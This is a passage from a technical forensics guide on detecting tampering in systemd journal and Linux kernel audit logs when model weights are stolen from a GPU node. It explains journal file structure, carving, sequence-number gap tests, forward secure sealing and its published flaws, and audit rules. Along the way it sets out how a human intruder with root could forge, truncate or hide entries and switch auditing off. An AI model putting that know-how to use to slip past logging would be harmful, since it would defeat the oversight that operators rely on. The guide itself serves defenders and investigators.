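- Each file lists the format features it uses. A version of journalctl that doesn't know one of the essential features refuses the file, so the analysis machine should have at least the node's version of systemd.
- `-k`, which selects kernel messages, also limits the output to one boot. `-b all` removes that limit.
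- JSON output replaces fields larger than 4,096 bytes with an empty value unless the analyst adds `--all`.
- `journalctl /usr/sbin/sshd` looks for that program on the analysis machine. `_EXE=/usr/sbin/sshd` searches the evidence for the path itself.

`journalctl --list-boots` gives a quick overview. It prints each boot's ID with the times of its first and last entry.

### Which fields a sender can't set

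An entry is a set of `NAME=value` fields. The program that sends a message chooses fields such as `MESSAGE`, `PRIORITY` and `SYSLOG_IDENTIFIER`, and systemd-journald doesn't check whether they are true. The daemon itself adds the fields that begin with an underscore, which systemd calls "trusted" because a sender can't alter them.

This helps to expose false messages. Any user can run the program `logger` and send a line that looks like a successful SSH login. The text log may show nothing unusual, but the fields in the systemd journal differ:

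| Field | Who sets it | Real login | Imitation by user 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `MESSAGE` | Sender | Accepted publickey for alice | The same text |
| `SYSLOG_IDENTIFIER` | Sender | `sshd` | `sshd` |
| `_UID` | Daemon | 0 | 1000 |
| `_EXE` | Daemon | `/usr/sbin/sshd` | `/usr/bin/logger` |
| `_SYSTEMD_UNIT` | Daemon | `ssh.service` | `session-57.scope` |

(Newer versions of OpenSSH log most of a session from a helper program, `sshd-session`, so its path is also genuine.)

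The trusted fields are less reliable in some cases. When a service writes to its standard output, the entry contains the process ID and user of the process that opened the connection, which may be a parent of the process that wrote the line. These entries have `_TRANSPORT=stdout`. A process can change its own name and command line, so `_COMM` and `_CMDLINE` are weaker evidence than `_EXE`. If a process exits right after logging, the daemon may be too late to read these three fields. The kernel also lets root attach another process's credentials to a message, so trusted fields are strong evidence only if the sender did not have root.

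Fields that begin with `OBJECT_` describe a process other than the sender. Only a program running as root can request them, but the daemon fills in the details.

The most useful fields for following one intruder are `_AUDIT_SESSION` and `_AUDIT_LOGINUID`, which hold the audit subsystem's session number and login user ID. If the person logged in as alice (UID 1000) becomes root, later entries have `_UID=0` but still `_AUDIT_LOGINUID=1000`. Filtering for `_AUDIT_SESSION=57` and the boot ID finds every message from that login's processes, including programs the investigator hadn't thought of. The boot ID is necessary because session numbers start again after a reboot. The journal may also contain copies of audit events, marked `_TRANSPORT=audit`.

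When a login session or service ends, systemd can log the resources it used, which may help in investigating a weight theft. The log message includes processor time by default. It also includes the number of bytes sent, in the field `IP_METRIC_EGRESS_BYTES`, if an administrator has turned on IP accounting. A session that sent 800 gigabytes would then stand out, but most nodes don't have this setting on.

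#### Two times for one entry

Most entries have two wall-clock times. `__REALTIME_TIMESTAMP` is when systemd-journald received the message, and `_SOURCE_REALTIME_TIMESTAMP` is an earlier time from the message's origin. Dörre and Ottenhues point out in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* that journalctl's default output shows the source time if there is one, but its verification doesn't check it. The `verbose`, `export` and `json` formats show the time of receipt.

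The two timestamps normally differ by a fraction of a second. A difference of hours may mean that the clock jumped, which often happens early in a boot, or that someone altered the entry. Each entry also has a monotonic timestamp, which counts from the start of the boot and doesn't jump when someone sets the clock. Together with the boot ID, it gives the order of events even if the wall clock was wrong.

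### How the file stores an entry

A systemd journal file is a header followed by a series of objects. systemd's *Journal File Format* describes seven types of object, and an investigator mainly needs three:

- A **DATA** object holds one field with its value, such as `_UID=0`. The file stores each value only once, however many entries use it.
- An **ENTRY** object holds the sequence number, both of the daemon's times and the boot ID, followed by the positions of the DATA objects that belong to the entry.
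- An **ENTRY_ARRAY** object is a list of the positions of entries. journalctl reads entries in order by following a chain of these lists, and each DATA object that several entries share has a chain of its own.

The header begins with the eight letters `LPKSHHRH`. It also contains the file's first and last sequence numbers, the times of the first and last entries, and the `seqnum_id`, a random number that identifies the series the sequence numbers belong to.

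To add an entry, the daemon appends any DATA objects the file doesn't have yet, appends the ENTRY object, and then updates the lists that point to it. The daemon changes very little of what it wrote earlier. If the machine crashes before the last step, the entry is in the file but journalctl doesn't find it. A program that ignores the lists and reads the objects one after another can still recover it.

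A byte in the header records the file's state. *Online* (1) means the daemon has the file open for writing, *offline* (0) means it has saved everything and marked the file as clean, and *archived* (2) means it will never write to the file again. By default, the daemon saves ordinary messages to disk and marks the file offline within five minutes. It does so immediately after a critical message.

Journal files copied from a running server, or from a drive whose power was cut, are therefore often still marked online, which is not a sign of tampering. When the daemon starts and finds a file that is damaged or still marked online, it renames the file with the ending `.journal~` and begins a new one.

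### Recovering entries from deleted or damaged files

If a deleted journal file's inode or extents survive, the investigator can recover it through the file system. If not, the investigator can try carving, which is fairly promising because journal objects have a fixed layout. Also, systemd-journald reserves disk space in large steps, often 8 MiB, which leaves the file in fewer pieces than a text log that grows line by line.

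The byte positions below count from the start of the header or object:

| Part | Useful positions |
|---|---|
| Header | Signature at 0, state at 16, `seqnum_id` at 72, header size at 88, size of the rest at 96 |
| ENTRY | Type (3) at 0, object size at 8, sequence number at 16, wall-clock time at 24, boot ID at 40, list of DATA positions from 64 |
| DATA | Type (1) at 0, compression flag at 1, object size at 8, field text from 64, or from 72 in the newer compact format |

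An investigator can recover a complete journal file from unallocated space by searching for `LPKSHHRH`, which marks the start of the file's header. The header records its own size and the size of the rest of the file. The investigator adds the two and copies that many bytes, starting at the marker. For example, a 272-byte header followed by 8,388,336 bytes makes a file of exactly 8 MiB. If the file was stored in one piece, journalctl can read the copy directly.

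**A fragment without a header** can still give a message and its time. An entry's new DATA objects come directly before its ENTRY object, so the message text and the time are usually within a few hundred bytes of each other. Fields that rarely change, such as `_EXE=/usr/sbin/sshd`, may be stored megabytes earlier in the file, in which case the fragment contains only their offsets.

Those positions are counted from the start of the original file, so the investigator must work out where the fragment belonged in it. Suppose the DATA object containing the message starts 1,200 bytes into the fragment, and the ENTRY object after it lists the DATA object's position as 5,244,080. The fragment then began at 5,244,080 − 1,200 = 5,242,880. This is a multiple of 4,096, as expected for a fragment that starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte disk block. After placing several fragments this way, the investigator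 can follow the positions from one fragment to another and fill in the missing fields.

The `xor_hash` checksum in the ENTRY object then shows whether the reassembled fields are the right ones. In newer files, the hash used for other checks depends on a number in the header, but `xor_hash` doesn't, so it works even when the header is lost. It covers all the entry's fields, so it can confirm only a complete entry.

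A fragment with only DATA objects proves that the text was once in a systemd journal file, but not necessarily when or how often it was logged. The file stores a message's text only once, even if the message was logged 50 times. A source time in a neighbouring object may help date the message.

#### What a plain text search misses

Searching a disk image for `MESSAGE=Accepted publickey for alice` can find an SSH login because the journal stores short fields as plain text. Searching for `Jan 31 11:17` finds nothing because the journal stores times as numbers of microseconds, with the lowest byte first. The investigator can instead search for the upper four bytes of those numbers, which are the same for all times within a block of about 72 minutes. For the block that includes 11:17 UTC on January 31, 2022, these bytes are `de d6 05 00`.

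By default, the daemon also compresses fields longer than 512 bytes. These tend to include the long command lines that start training jobs, detailed error messages, and sudo commands with many arguments. A plain text search of the image may miss a checkpoint path that appears only in such a field. journalctl decompresses these fields when it reads an intact file. In unallocated space, the investigator has to find the DATA object, read its compression flag and decompress the content before searching it. Current versions normally use Zstandard, whose compressed data begins with the bytes `28 b5 2f fd`.

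### Reading an archived file's name

When a file reaches its size or age limit, the daemon archives it under a longer name and starts a new one. MCSI gives this example:

`system@4fb6d9796a12419c82852527dfb56fb6-0000000000000001-0005d6deeda8543d.journal`

The part after the @ sign is the `seqnum_id`. The next part is the first entry's sequence number in hexadecimal, which is 1 here. The last part is that entry's time in microseconds since the start of 1970. `0005d6deeda8543d` is 1,643,627,841,868,861 in decimal. Dropping the last six digits leaves 1,643,627,841 seconds, or January 31, 2022, 11:17:21 UTC.

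MCSI converts this to 10:17 PM "AEST", but that is daylight time, which is eleven hours ahead of UTC. Australian Eastern Standard Time is ten hours ahead, so the time in AEST is 9:17 PM. In an investigation, an error like this could place a login before the event that caused it, so it is safer to keep all timestamps in UTC.

A `.journal~` file is named differently. The first number after the @ sign is the time the daemon set the file aside, and the second is random.

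The name of an archived journal file can survive in directory blocks or the file-system journal after the file's content is gone. It shows that a file existed with entries starting at the time given in the name.

### Testing for missing entries

systemd-journald numbers entries consecutively across all the files with the same `seqnum_id`. A number missing from `system.journal` may simply be in a user's file, so the test has to include every file in the series.

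1. Run `journalctl --header` on the whole directory. For each file, it prints the `seqnum_id`, the first and last sequence numbers and the times of the first and last entries.
2. Group the files by `seqnum_id` and sort each group by sequence number.
3. Look for places where one system archive ends well before the next one begins.
4. Count the entries in users' files that have numbers in that range. From systemd 254, `-o export` prints each entry's number as `__SEQNUM`.

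Suppose one system archive ends at sequence number 388,700 and the next begins at 410,001. Neither archive contains the 21,300 numbers in between. Users' journal files with the same `seqnum_id` hold 1,100 of them, so 20,200 entries are missing.

If the neighbouring archives each hold about 20,000 entries, the most likely explanation for the gap is that one whole archive is gone. Its name should have contained the same `seqnum_id` and a first sequence number at or soon after 388,701, which is `5ee5d` in hexadecimal. The investigator can search the image for that name. If the node normally logs 5,000 entries an hour, the timestamps on either side of the gap should be about four hours apart.

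#### Innocent causes

| Cause | Typical pattern | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Size or age limit | The oldest numbers are missing | Total size near the limit, or an age limit in the settings |
| Damage or a power cut | A `.journal~` file covers the range | Disk errors, or a message that the daemon replaced a damaged file |
| Lost entries in memory | The boot ID changes at the gap | A crash or reboot at that time |
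| Incomplete collection | Users' files or `/run` are absent from the copy | The file list of the original image |

To stay within its **size limits**, journald deletes the oldest archives first. By default, the journal may use 10% of its file system, up to 4 GiB, and each file may grow to 128 MiB. On a GPU node with a 1.92-terabyte system volume, this leaves room for about 32 full files. Normal clean-up can't easily explain a gap in the middle while older system archives remain. It can remove a user's archive that began early and continued for a long time, but that leaves many scattered sequence numbers missing, not 20,200 in a row.

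**Damage** usually leaves the affected file on disk, because the daemon renames it instead of deleting it. The investigator should try to recover the missing numbers by reading the file's objects one by one. If no `.journal~` file exists and the kernel logged no disk errors, damage is a weak explanation.

**Entries in memory** are lost only if the system reboots or crashes, so the last entry before the gap and the first entry after it have different boot IDs. If the IDs match, no reboot took place between them. On some systems, the daemon also switches back to memory shortly before a shutdown so that `/var` can be unmounted, which loses a few final messages. A jump in the sequence numbers at the start of a boot may also come from entries that the daemon first kept in memory. Investigators can check whether such jumps are normal by looking at earlier boots of the same node or at a healthy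 node with the same image.

Rate limiting doesn't cause gaps in the journal's sequence numbers. If a service sends more than 10,000 messages in 30 seconds, journald drops the rest before numbering them and logs how many it dropped. The threshold is several times higher when there is plenty of free disk space.

#### A gap in time without a gap in numbers

If someone stops systemd-journald, messages sent while it is stopped never get a sequence number. The numbering therefore looks complete even though the journal has no entries for that period. The daemon normally logs when it stops and starts, and those two messages give the exact times.

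Stopping the journal daemon also cuts the connections through which services send their standard output, and according to the daemon's manual page, each service stays disconnected until it restarts. An ordinary restart of the daemon keeps these connections. If several long-running services stopped logging at the same moment while sshd, which sends its logs by another route, continued, someone probably stopped the daemon rather than restarting it.

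Someone with root can also rewrite a file and renumber its entries so that no numbers are missing. An unbroken series is therefore only weak evidence that nobody changed anything. A gap is fairly strong evidence of deletion if it has no innocent cause.

### What verification checks

`journalctl --verify` tests whether a journal file is internally consistent. It recalculates the hash of each field, checks that entries point to real DATA objects, and checks that the monotonic time never runs backwards within a boot. These checks find accidental damage and simple edits. For example, someone who changes `203.0.113.7` to another address with a general-purpose editor leaves a field that no longer matches its hash.

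But these hashes contain no secret, so someone can write a program to recalculate them. Without a verification key, a passed check shows only that the file is well formed.

### Forward secure sealing

Forward secure sealing adds a secret to the check. It is designed to stop an intruder who takes over a server from changing older entries unnoticed, even with full access to the files and the current key.

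An administrator starts it with `journalctl --setup-keys`, which creates two keys. The *sealing key* stays on the server. The administrator stores the *verification key* somewhere else, for example on a phone that scans it as a QR code. Sealing then works in *epochs*, which last 15 minutes by default:

1. During epoch *i*, the server has the key *kᵢ*.
2. When the epoch is over, systemd-journald calculates an HMAC from *kᵢ* and everything it has added to the file since the last seal. An HMAC is a checksum that nobody can produce without the key. The daemon stores it in the file as a TAG object.
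3. It calculates the next key, *kᵢ₊₁*, from *kᵢ* with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and erases *kᵢ*.

An intruder who arrives in epoch *i* + 1 finds only *kᵢ₊₁*. They can calculate all later keys from it but no earlier ones, so they can't make a valid seal for epoch *i*. The holder of the verification key can calculate every key and can jump straight to a distant one, which avoids 2,976 separate steps after 31 days at 96 epochs a day.

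Sealing protects the record of an intruder's login only if the epoch containing it ends before they become root. Suppose epochs begin on the quarter hour, and an intruder logs in as alice at 02:14. If they become root at 02:20, the login record is protected because the daemon has already sealed that epoch and erased its key. If they become root at 02:14:30, the key for 02:00 to 02:15 is still on the server, and they can rewrite everything back to 02:00, including their own login. A shorter interval reduces this window but uses more processor time.

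To check a sealed file, the investigator copies it to a clean machine and runs `journalctl --verify --verify-key=` with the verification key. The output includes the period for which the seals are valid. The key should never go onto the suspect machine, because anyone who has it can forge seals.

Most servers don't have seals to check. The `Seal=` setting is on by default but does nothing until an administrator creates the keys. `journalctl --header` lists `SEALED` among a sealed file's features.

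#### Flaws in the sealing

Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three ways to defeat the check, all of which had existed since the feature appeared in 2012:

- **Forged entries** (CVE-2023-31439). The check rejected entries that were too new for their seal but accepted some that were too old. An intruder could invent or change past entries and seal them with the current key.
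- **Unnoticed truncation** (CVE-2023-31438). The daemon wrote no seal for an epoch without entries. An intruder could therefore remove the end of the log, and the result looked like a quiet period.
- **Hidden entries** (CVE-2023-31437). The seals don't cover the lists that journalctl uses for filtered searches, and the check tested those lists incompletely. An entry could disappear from the view of one service while remaining in the file.

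The first flaw removed the protection completely. To demonstrate it, Dörre and Ottenhues ran systemd-journald with a simulated clock and gave a test program the journal file and the current key. The altered file passed verification for the same period as the original but showed different entries.

Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws to the systemd developers in January 2023. In March the developers denied that any of them was a vulnerability, and soon stopped replying. *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* (2023), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), still marks the hidden-entries flaw as disputed. After publishing their work, Dörre and Ottenhues submitted fixes, and the developers accepted those for the first two flaws, which are in systemd 255, released in December 2023. The denial is hard to defend for at least the first flaw, because the demonstration produced the "unnoticed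 alteration" that the manual promises protection against.

The fix for truncation is incomplete because the daemon still writes an extra seal when it stops. If it stopped during the last complete epoch before the break-in, an intruder can remove that epoch's later entries and the journal will still pass verification. Dörre and Ottenhues also did not settle whether verification detects a whole file missing from a series, so sealed files still need the sequence number test.

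For the hidden-entries flaw, the investigator can avoid the affected lists by exporting all entries without a filter and searching the exported text.

#### Which distributions have the fixes

| Distribution | systemd version | Both fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 249 | No |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 255 | Yes |
| Debian 12 | 252 | No |
| Debian 13 | 257 | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | 252 | No |
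| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | 257 | Yes, if the package supports sealing |

These answers are based on version numbers. Distributions sometimes add fixes to older versions, so the package's changelog takes precedence. Debian's *NEWS* file shows version 259 in forky, the release after Debian 13.

An analyst with systemd 255 or later can apply the stricter check for forged entries to a journal file from an older system such as Debian 12, because that fix changed only the verification program. The fix for truncation also changed how the daemon writes seals. Files from older versions lack the seals for empty epochs, and no later program can add them.

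Some distributions leave out sealing. Jędrzejewski-Szmek removed it from a systemd package in 2022 (*Drop forward-secure-sealing code from sd-journal and tools*) after asking Fedora's developers who used it. The only person who replied had tried it once, when it was new. In *Systemd journal forward secure sealing*, a user on Fedora's forum shows that `journalctl --setup-keys` fails on Fedora because the package lacks the feature. The investigator shouldn't try that command on a suspect node, since it creates new keys if it works. A safe alternative is `journalctl --version`, which lists `-GCRYPT` if the package lacks the cryptographic library that sealing needs.

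In *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*, Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2023) also proposed removing the feature from systemd, but the manual for version 261 still describes it.

#### What sealing can't cover

Sealing can't protect journal entries from the epoch in which the intruder gets root, or any later entries, because the intruder can then write a false history with valid seals. In a theft of model weights, this unprotected period often includes the copying, because reading the checkpoints may require root.

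Sealing also can't stop someone from deleting files. Fedora's *are you using journalctl FSS consistency checks?*, a message to the distribution's developers, makes this point about older files in particular. Sealing applies only to files on disk, so a node that keeps the systemd journal in memory has no seals. A seal shows that an entry hasn't changed since the daemon sealed it, but not that the information the program sent was accurate.

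To cover the period after the break-in, the investigator needs a copy of the journal entries that the node sent to another machine as they arrived. `systemd-journal-upload` can send them, and since systemd version 256 the journal daemon itself can forward them over a network connection. Many clusters also collect text logs centrally. If the collected copy contains entries with the missing numbers 388,701 to 410,000, the investigator recovers the deleted messages and knows that the node wrote them.

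## Reading kernel audit records

The systemd journal mostly contains messages that programs write about their own activity. A program like `cp` writes no such messages, but it must make a system call to open each file, and the kernel's audit subsystem can record that call if a rule covers it. Most servers have no such rule loaded, so the investigator needs to know which rules were active before concluding anything from a missing record.

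### From a system call to `audit.log`

A *system call* is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Faith, in *audit.c*, the kernel source file that manages audit records, shows most of the path they take:

1. When a system call finishes, the kernel compares it with the loaded rules. If none matches, it normally produces no record.
2. If a rule matches, the kernel checks its queue. When too many records are waiting, it makes the process wait, by default for up to 60 seconds. If the queue is still too long, the kernel drops the record and increases a counter of lost records.
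3. Otherwise, the kernel gives the event a time and a serial number, which is the audit subsystem's sequence number, and puts the text in the queue.
4. A kernel thread called kauditd sends each record through netlink, a message channel between the kernel and programs. One copy goes to any program that has subscribed to a broadcast group, and another to auditd.
5. auditd writes the record to `/var/log/audit/audit.log` and can pass it to plugins, some of which forward it to another machine.

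Programs like sshd and sudo can also submit their own messages, which need no rule. The kernel prefixes each one with the sender's process ID, user ID and login user ID. The text inside `msg='...'` comes from the program and is only as reliable as that program.

### Where second copies go

If auditd isn't running, the kernel prints the records to the kernel message buffer. systemd-journald normally reads that buffer, so the records also reach the systemd journal, marked `_TRANSPORT=kernel`. This copy is often incomplete because the kernel limits how fast it prints. It also gives record types as numbers, so an investigator has to search for `type=1300` instead of `type=SYSCALL`. The other types to search for are `1302` (PATH), `1307` (CWD), `1309` (EXECVE) and `1327` (PROCTITLE).

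systemd-journald can also subscribe to the broadcast group, which is where its `_TRANSPORT=audit` entries come from. Poettering (2020), in *multicast listeners and audit events to kmsg*, explains that taking auditd's own stream instead would have shut auditd out.

According to Debian's *journald.conf.xml*, the source of a systemd manual page, `Audit=` only controls whether systemd-journald turns kernel auditing on or off. Whether it collects the records depends on a separate unit, `systemd-journald-audit.socket`. Debian has disabled that unit by default since version 253 of its systemd package.

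| Distribution | auditd installed by default | systemd-journald subscribes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | No | No |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | No | Probably not, as its package comes from Debian |
| Fedora | Usually, but not on CoreOS | Yes |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Yes | Usually not |

Administrators change these defaults, so the investigator should search the systemd journal for `_TRANSPORT=audit` on every distribution. A disabled socket isn't suspicious in itself. In 2019 Steve Grubb, who maintains the audit tools, told a user how to turn it off to avoid duplicate copies in the systemd journal and rsyslog.

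In automated tests from NixOS, another distribution, the same record appeared in `audit.log` and the systemd journal when auditd was running. With only systemd-journald running, it appeared in the systemd journal and the kernel message buffer. A further check was meant to confirm that auditd keeps records out of the buffer, but it queries the wrong test machine. The kernel source indicates that auditd does keep them out, except when delivery to auditd fails.

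The subscribed copy can have gaps of its own, because the kernel doesn't resend a record that a subscriber misses.

### Decoding one event

Suppose alice (user ID 1000) uses sudo to copy a checkpoint, and a rule covers the directory `/weights`. The event consists of four records. This example leaves out some of the less useful fields:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1773196267.412:88213): arch=c000003e syscall=257 success=yes exit=3 a2=0 ppid=41876 pid=41877 auid=1000 uid=0 tty=pts2 ses=57 comm="cp" exe="/usr/bin/cp" key="weights"
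type=CWD msg=audit(1773196267.412:88213): cwd="/home/alice"
type=PATH msg=audit(1773196267.412:88213): item=0 name="/weights/step9000.pt" inode=7340113 dev=00:35 mode=0100640 ouid=2001
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1773196267.412:88213): proctitle=6370002F776569676874732F73746570393030302E7074002F73637261746368
```

**The time and serial number** are the same in all four records, which shows that they belong together. The time is given in seconds since the start of 1970, so 1,773,196,267 is March 11, 2026, 02:31:07 UTC, and `.412` adds the milliseconds. The serial number is 88213. Woodhouse's early kernel change, *AUDIT*, extended serial numbers to all messages because several can occur in one millisecond.

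**SYSCALL** describes the request and the process that made it. `arch=c000003e` means 64-bit x86, where call 257 is `openat`, which opens a file. On an Arm node, the same call is number 56. `a2=0` means `cp` asked for read access only, and `success=yes` means the call succeeded. `exit=3` is the number the process then used for the open file. `key` is a label the administrator gave the rule.

**CWD** gives the process's working directory, which the investigator needs if the PATH record contains a relative name.

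The **PATH** record identifies the file by name, inode number and device number. A device number starting with `00:` is typical of network storage, in which case the inode number refers to a file on that storage, not on the node's own drives.

**PROCTITLE** contains the command line. The kernel writes a string in hexadecimal if it includes a space, a quotation mark or an unprintable character, such as the zero bytes that separate the arguments here, so a plain text search for a path can miss it in this record. `63 70 00` is "cp" and a separator, and the rest decodes to `/weights/step9000.pt` and `/scratch`. The field holds at most 128 bytes, and a process can change its own title.

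The more reliable source for the command line is an **EXECVE** record, which the kernel writes when a program starts. It belongs to a separate event and exists only if another rule covers program starts:

```
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1773196267.409:88212): argc=3 a0="cp" a1="/weights/step9000.pt" a2="/scratch"
```

The SYSCALL record of event 88212 should have the same process ID, 41877, which connects the two events.

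Together, the records show that `cp`, running as root in alice's session, opened the checkpoint for reading, but not how many bytes it read or whether the copy succeeded.

On the analysis machine, `ausearch` puts the records of an event together and translates most fields:

`ausearch -if /mnt/evidence/var/log/audit -a 88213 -i`

The `-i` option can take account names from the analysis machine, where user ID 1000 may belong to someone else. Recent versions of auditd avoid this by adding the names when they write the log, as in `AUID="alice"`. For older logs, the investigator should look up the ID in the node's own `/etc/passwd`.

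### The login user ID

In the example, `uid=0` is root, but the login user ID, `auid=1000`, is still alice's, because sudo and su change only the ordinary user IDs. `ausearch --session 57` finds the session's other audit records. As in the systemd journal, the search must be limited to one boot.

A process needs no special privilege to set its login ID for the first time, but changing it later requires a privilege that root normally has. An administrator can forbid changes with the `loginuid_immutable` setting. While auditing is on, the kernel writes a LOGIN record of each attempt to set or change the ID, with the old and new values. At an ordinary login, `old-auid` is 4294967295, which means "unset". If it is a real user's number, someone changed or tried to change the ID of an existing session.

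Processes that system services start at boot usually have an unset audit user ID (`auid`), as do their children. On a GPU node, these often include training jobs and containers. An intruder who came in through an exposed job agent may therefore appear as `auid=4294967295`, and the investigator has to trace the activity through parent process IDs or the scheduler's records.

### What a default installation records

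Red Hat's standard rule file sets the queue length and a few other options but contains no rules for files or programs. `audit.log` therefore mainly contains:

- logins, sessions and failed passwords, from sshd and PAM
- commands run with sudo (USER_CMD)
- services that systemd starts and stops
- changes to accounts
- access that SELinux, a security module, denied
- changes to the audit settings themselves

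These records can replace much of a cleared `/var/log/secure`, but they don't show ordinary file reads. Fedora's default rules include `-a task,never`, which turns off system call records for every process started after it loads, regardless of any other system call rules.

To find the rules that were active, the investigator runs `auditctl -l` on the live node, which lists the rules the kernel is using now. The files in `/etc/audit/rules.d` list the rules that should load at boot, and CONFIG_CHANGE records in the log show when rules were added or removed. If no rule covered `/weights` on March 11, the lack of read events that day is not evidence that the files went unread.

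### Rules for a weights directory

Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* uses the example of recording an event whenever someone reads one secret file. The same method works for a directory. Three rules would cover most of a simple theft:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/weights -F perm=r -k weights
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k net
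```

The first rule records each time a process opens a file under `/weights` for reading. The second records programs started in login sessions, and the third records their outgoing connections, with the destination address in a SOCKADDR record. Because 32-bit programs use different system call numbers, recording them requires the same rules with `arch=b32`.

The `auid` conditions reduce the number of records by excluding processes whose `auid` is unset. Those may include the thief's if they used a job agent, so the first rule has no `auid` condition.

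A rule also has to apply to the right file system. If `/weights` is a network mount and the rule loads before the file system is mounted, the rule may cover only the empty directory underneath. The operator can test this on a healthy node by reading one file in `/weights` and running `ausearch -k weights`.

These rules record nothing from before they were loaded. A process that opened a checkpoint before then can keep reading it without triggering a new event. *Minding the Gap*, by Kimm, Mishra and Sekar, warns more generally that histories reconstructed from audit logs can be incomplete or wrong because context is missing and some events are not captured.

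#### The cost on a busy node

Auditing overhead depends mainly on how many events match. Copying an 800-gigabyte checkpoint stored in 200 files produces about 200 events under the first rule. A rule that recorded every `read` call would produce about 763,000, assuming 1 MiB per call. At roughly a kilobyte each, those events would fill over 700 megabytes of log, but auditd by default keeps only five files of 8 megabytes each.

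The operator can use a rule that audits each checkpoint open, but auditing every read would add too much overhead. The operator should also keep training datasets out of the watched directory, because some jobs open thousands of small files a second.

The developers intended audit events to be rare. According to a 2015 message on the Linux-audit mailing list, hundreds per second mean something is seriously wrong with the rules. That year, a user reported on the same list, in *Linux audit performance impact*, that a machine capable of 200,000 open and close calls a second managed only 3,000 when auditing covered those calls. The figure is dated, but it shows why administrators often avoid broad rules.

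### Testing for missing events

The kernel counts events from 1 after each boot. To look for gaps, the investigator:

1. combines `audit.log` with its rotated copies, where `audit.log.1` is the newest and the highest number the oldest
2. removes all records whose type begins with `DAEMON_`
3. splits the rest at each reboot and sorts each part by serial number
4. lists the missing numbers and looks for them in other copies, such as the systemd journal, where the field `_AUDIT_ID` contains the serial number

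The second step is necessary because auditd writes its own start, stop and error records and numbers them with a separate counter. In the source code published by CentOS, that counter starts at a random number below 10,000.

A gap in the kernel audit records is harder to interpret than one in the systemd journal, because the kernel can drop records both before and after it assigns a serial number.

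| Cause | Serial numbers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel queue too long | Often no gap | Lost-record counter rises |
| Rate limit, or failed delivery to auditd | Gap, or events with some records missing | Lost-record counter rises |
| auditd not running | Gap | DAEMON_END or a new DAEMON_START; some records in the kernel message buffer |
| auditd stopped writing because the disk was full | Gap | A warning from auditd in the system log |
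| Rotation | Oldest numbers missing | Full set of rotated files, each near the size limit |
| Reboot | Numbering starts again | New boot ID |
| Deletion | Gap | None of the above |

The lost-record counter is the `lost` value in the output of `auditctl -s`. It exists only in memory, so the investigator has to save it before cutting the power. When the kernel loses records, it also prints a message containing `audit_lost=`, which may survive in the systemd journal. Root can reset the counter, but the kernel then creates a CONFIG_CHANGE record with the old value.

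Suppose `audit.log` is missing 3,500 events, jumping from event 88,300 at 02:33 to event 91,801 at 02:47. The node did not reboot, auditd did not restart and the disk had free space. The kernel's count of lost records is 12, and nobody has reset it. Overload can't explain the gap, because each completely lost event would have added at least one to that count. Deletion is therefore the most likely explanation.

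If auditd isn't running and the node booted without the kernel option `audit=1`, the kernel prints the records and then discards them without adding them to the counter. The investigator therefore has to rule out a stopped daemon separately.

Some sites run go-audit, a program from Slack, instead of auditd. According to *go audit*, the error "no buffer space available" means that the program is receiving data more slowly than the node produces it, so the error is a sign of overload rather than deletion.

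As with the systemd journal, an unbroken run of serial numbers is weak evidence that no records were deleted, because `audit.log` is plain text without seals and root can renumber it. But an intruder who renumbers it also has to make the same changes in every other copy to avoid a mismatch.

### Records of changes to auditing

An intruder who switches auditing off often leaves a record of doing so. The kernel creates the CONFIG_CHANGE record before it makes the change:

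`op=set audit_enabled=0 old=1 auid=1000 ses=57 res=1`

This shows that someone in alice's session turned auditing off. Removing a rule normally leaves a similar record with `op=remove_rule`. If an administrator has locked the settings with `auditctl -e 2`, the kernel rejects changes until the next reboot and records each attempt with `res=0`.

When a process signals auditd to terminate, the kernel stores the sender's process ID and login user ID, and auditd can include them in its DAEMON_END record. If someone stops the daemon through systemd, the sender is systemd, so the investigator has to look for the command in the systemd journal.

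When auditd is forcibly killed, it cannot write a DAEMON_END record, so the next DAEMON_START in the log has no DAEMON_END before it. A crash or power cut leaves the same pattern, so the investigator compares boot IDs and kernel messages from that time.

Normal maintenance also produces these records. A package update can restart auditd, and every boot reloads the rules. Changes from a login session at 02:30, just before a gap, are much more suspicious than the same changes during a planned update.

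### What research has measured

The high loss figures recently reported for Linux auditing don't describe an ordinary installation. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested QuickLog2, a version of the Linux audit system modified to add cryptographic protection. In seven stress tests with 16 threads, its losses ranged from 31% of log data during a kernel compile to 98% in a program that read and wrote in a tight loop. Their own system, Nitro, lost at most 2.2%. They left plain auditd out of the comparison, and some of QuickLog2's losses came from the way its protection interacts with the audit queue.

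*eAudit*, a 2024 paper by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, tested plain auditd by having it record 80 kinds of system call, including every read and write. In two single-threaded tests, auditd lost no records but made one program about five times slower and the other about eight times slower. This is probably because the kernel makes processes wait when the audit queue is too long. On a node with default settings, the first sign of overload may therefore be a slow training job. The `backlog_wait_time_actual` value in the output of `auditctl -s` shows how long processes have waited.

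The same test produced 26 gigabytes of log in three minutes. At that rate, auditd's default five files would hold about 0.3 seconds of records, so rotation could remove far more evidence than the kernel loses.

Mishra and Sekar found in *Sealing the Window* that auditd's overhead grew from about 40% with one processor core in use to 350% with eight. They too recorded a broad set of system calls at high rates. A few rules on a weights directory should add far less overhead, but none of these experiments used a GPU node, so the operator should measure it there.

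*vCause* (2026) reports that its system for making audit log analysis verifiable adds less than 1% overhead to a server already running auditd. This figure excludes the overhead of auditd itself.

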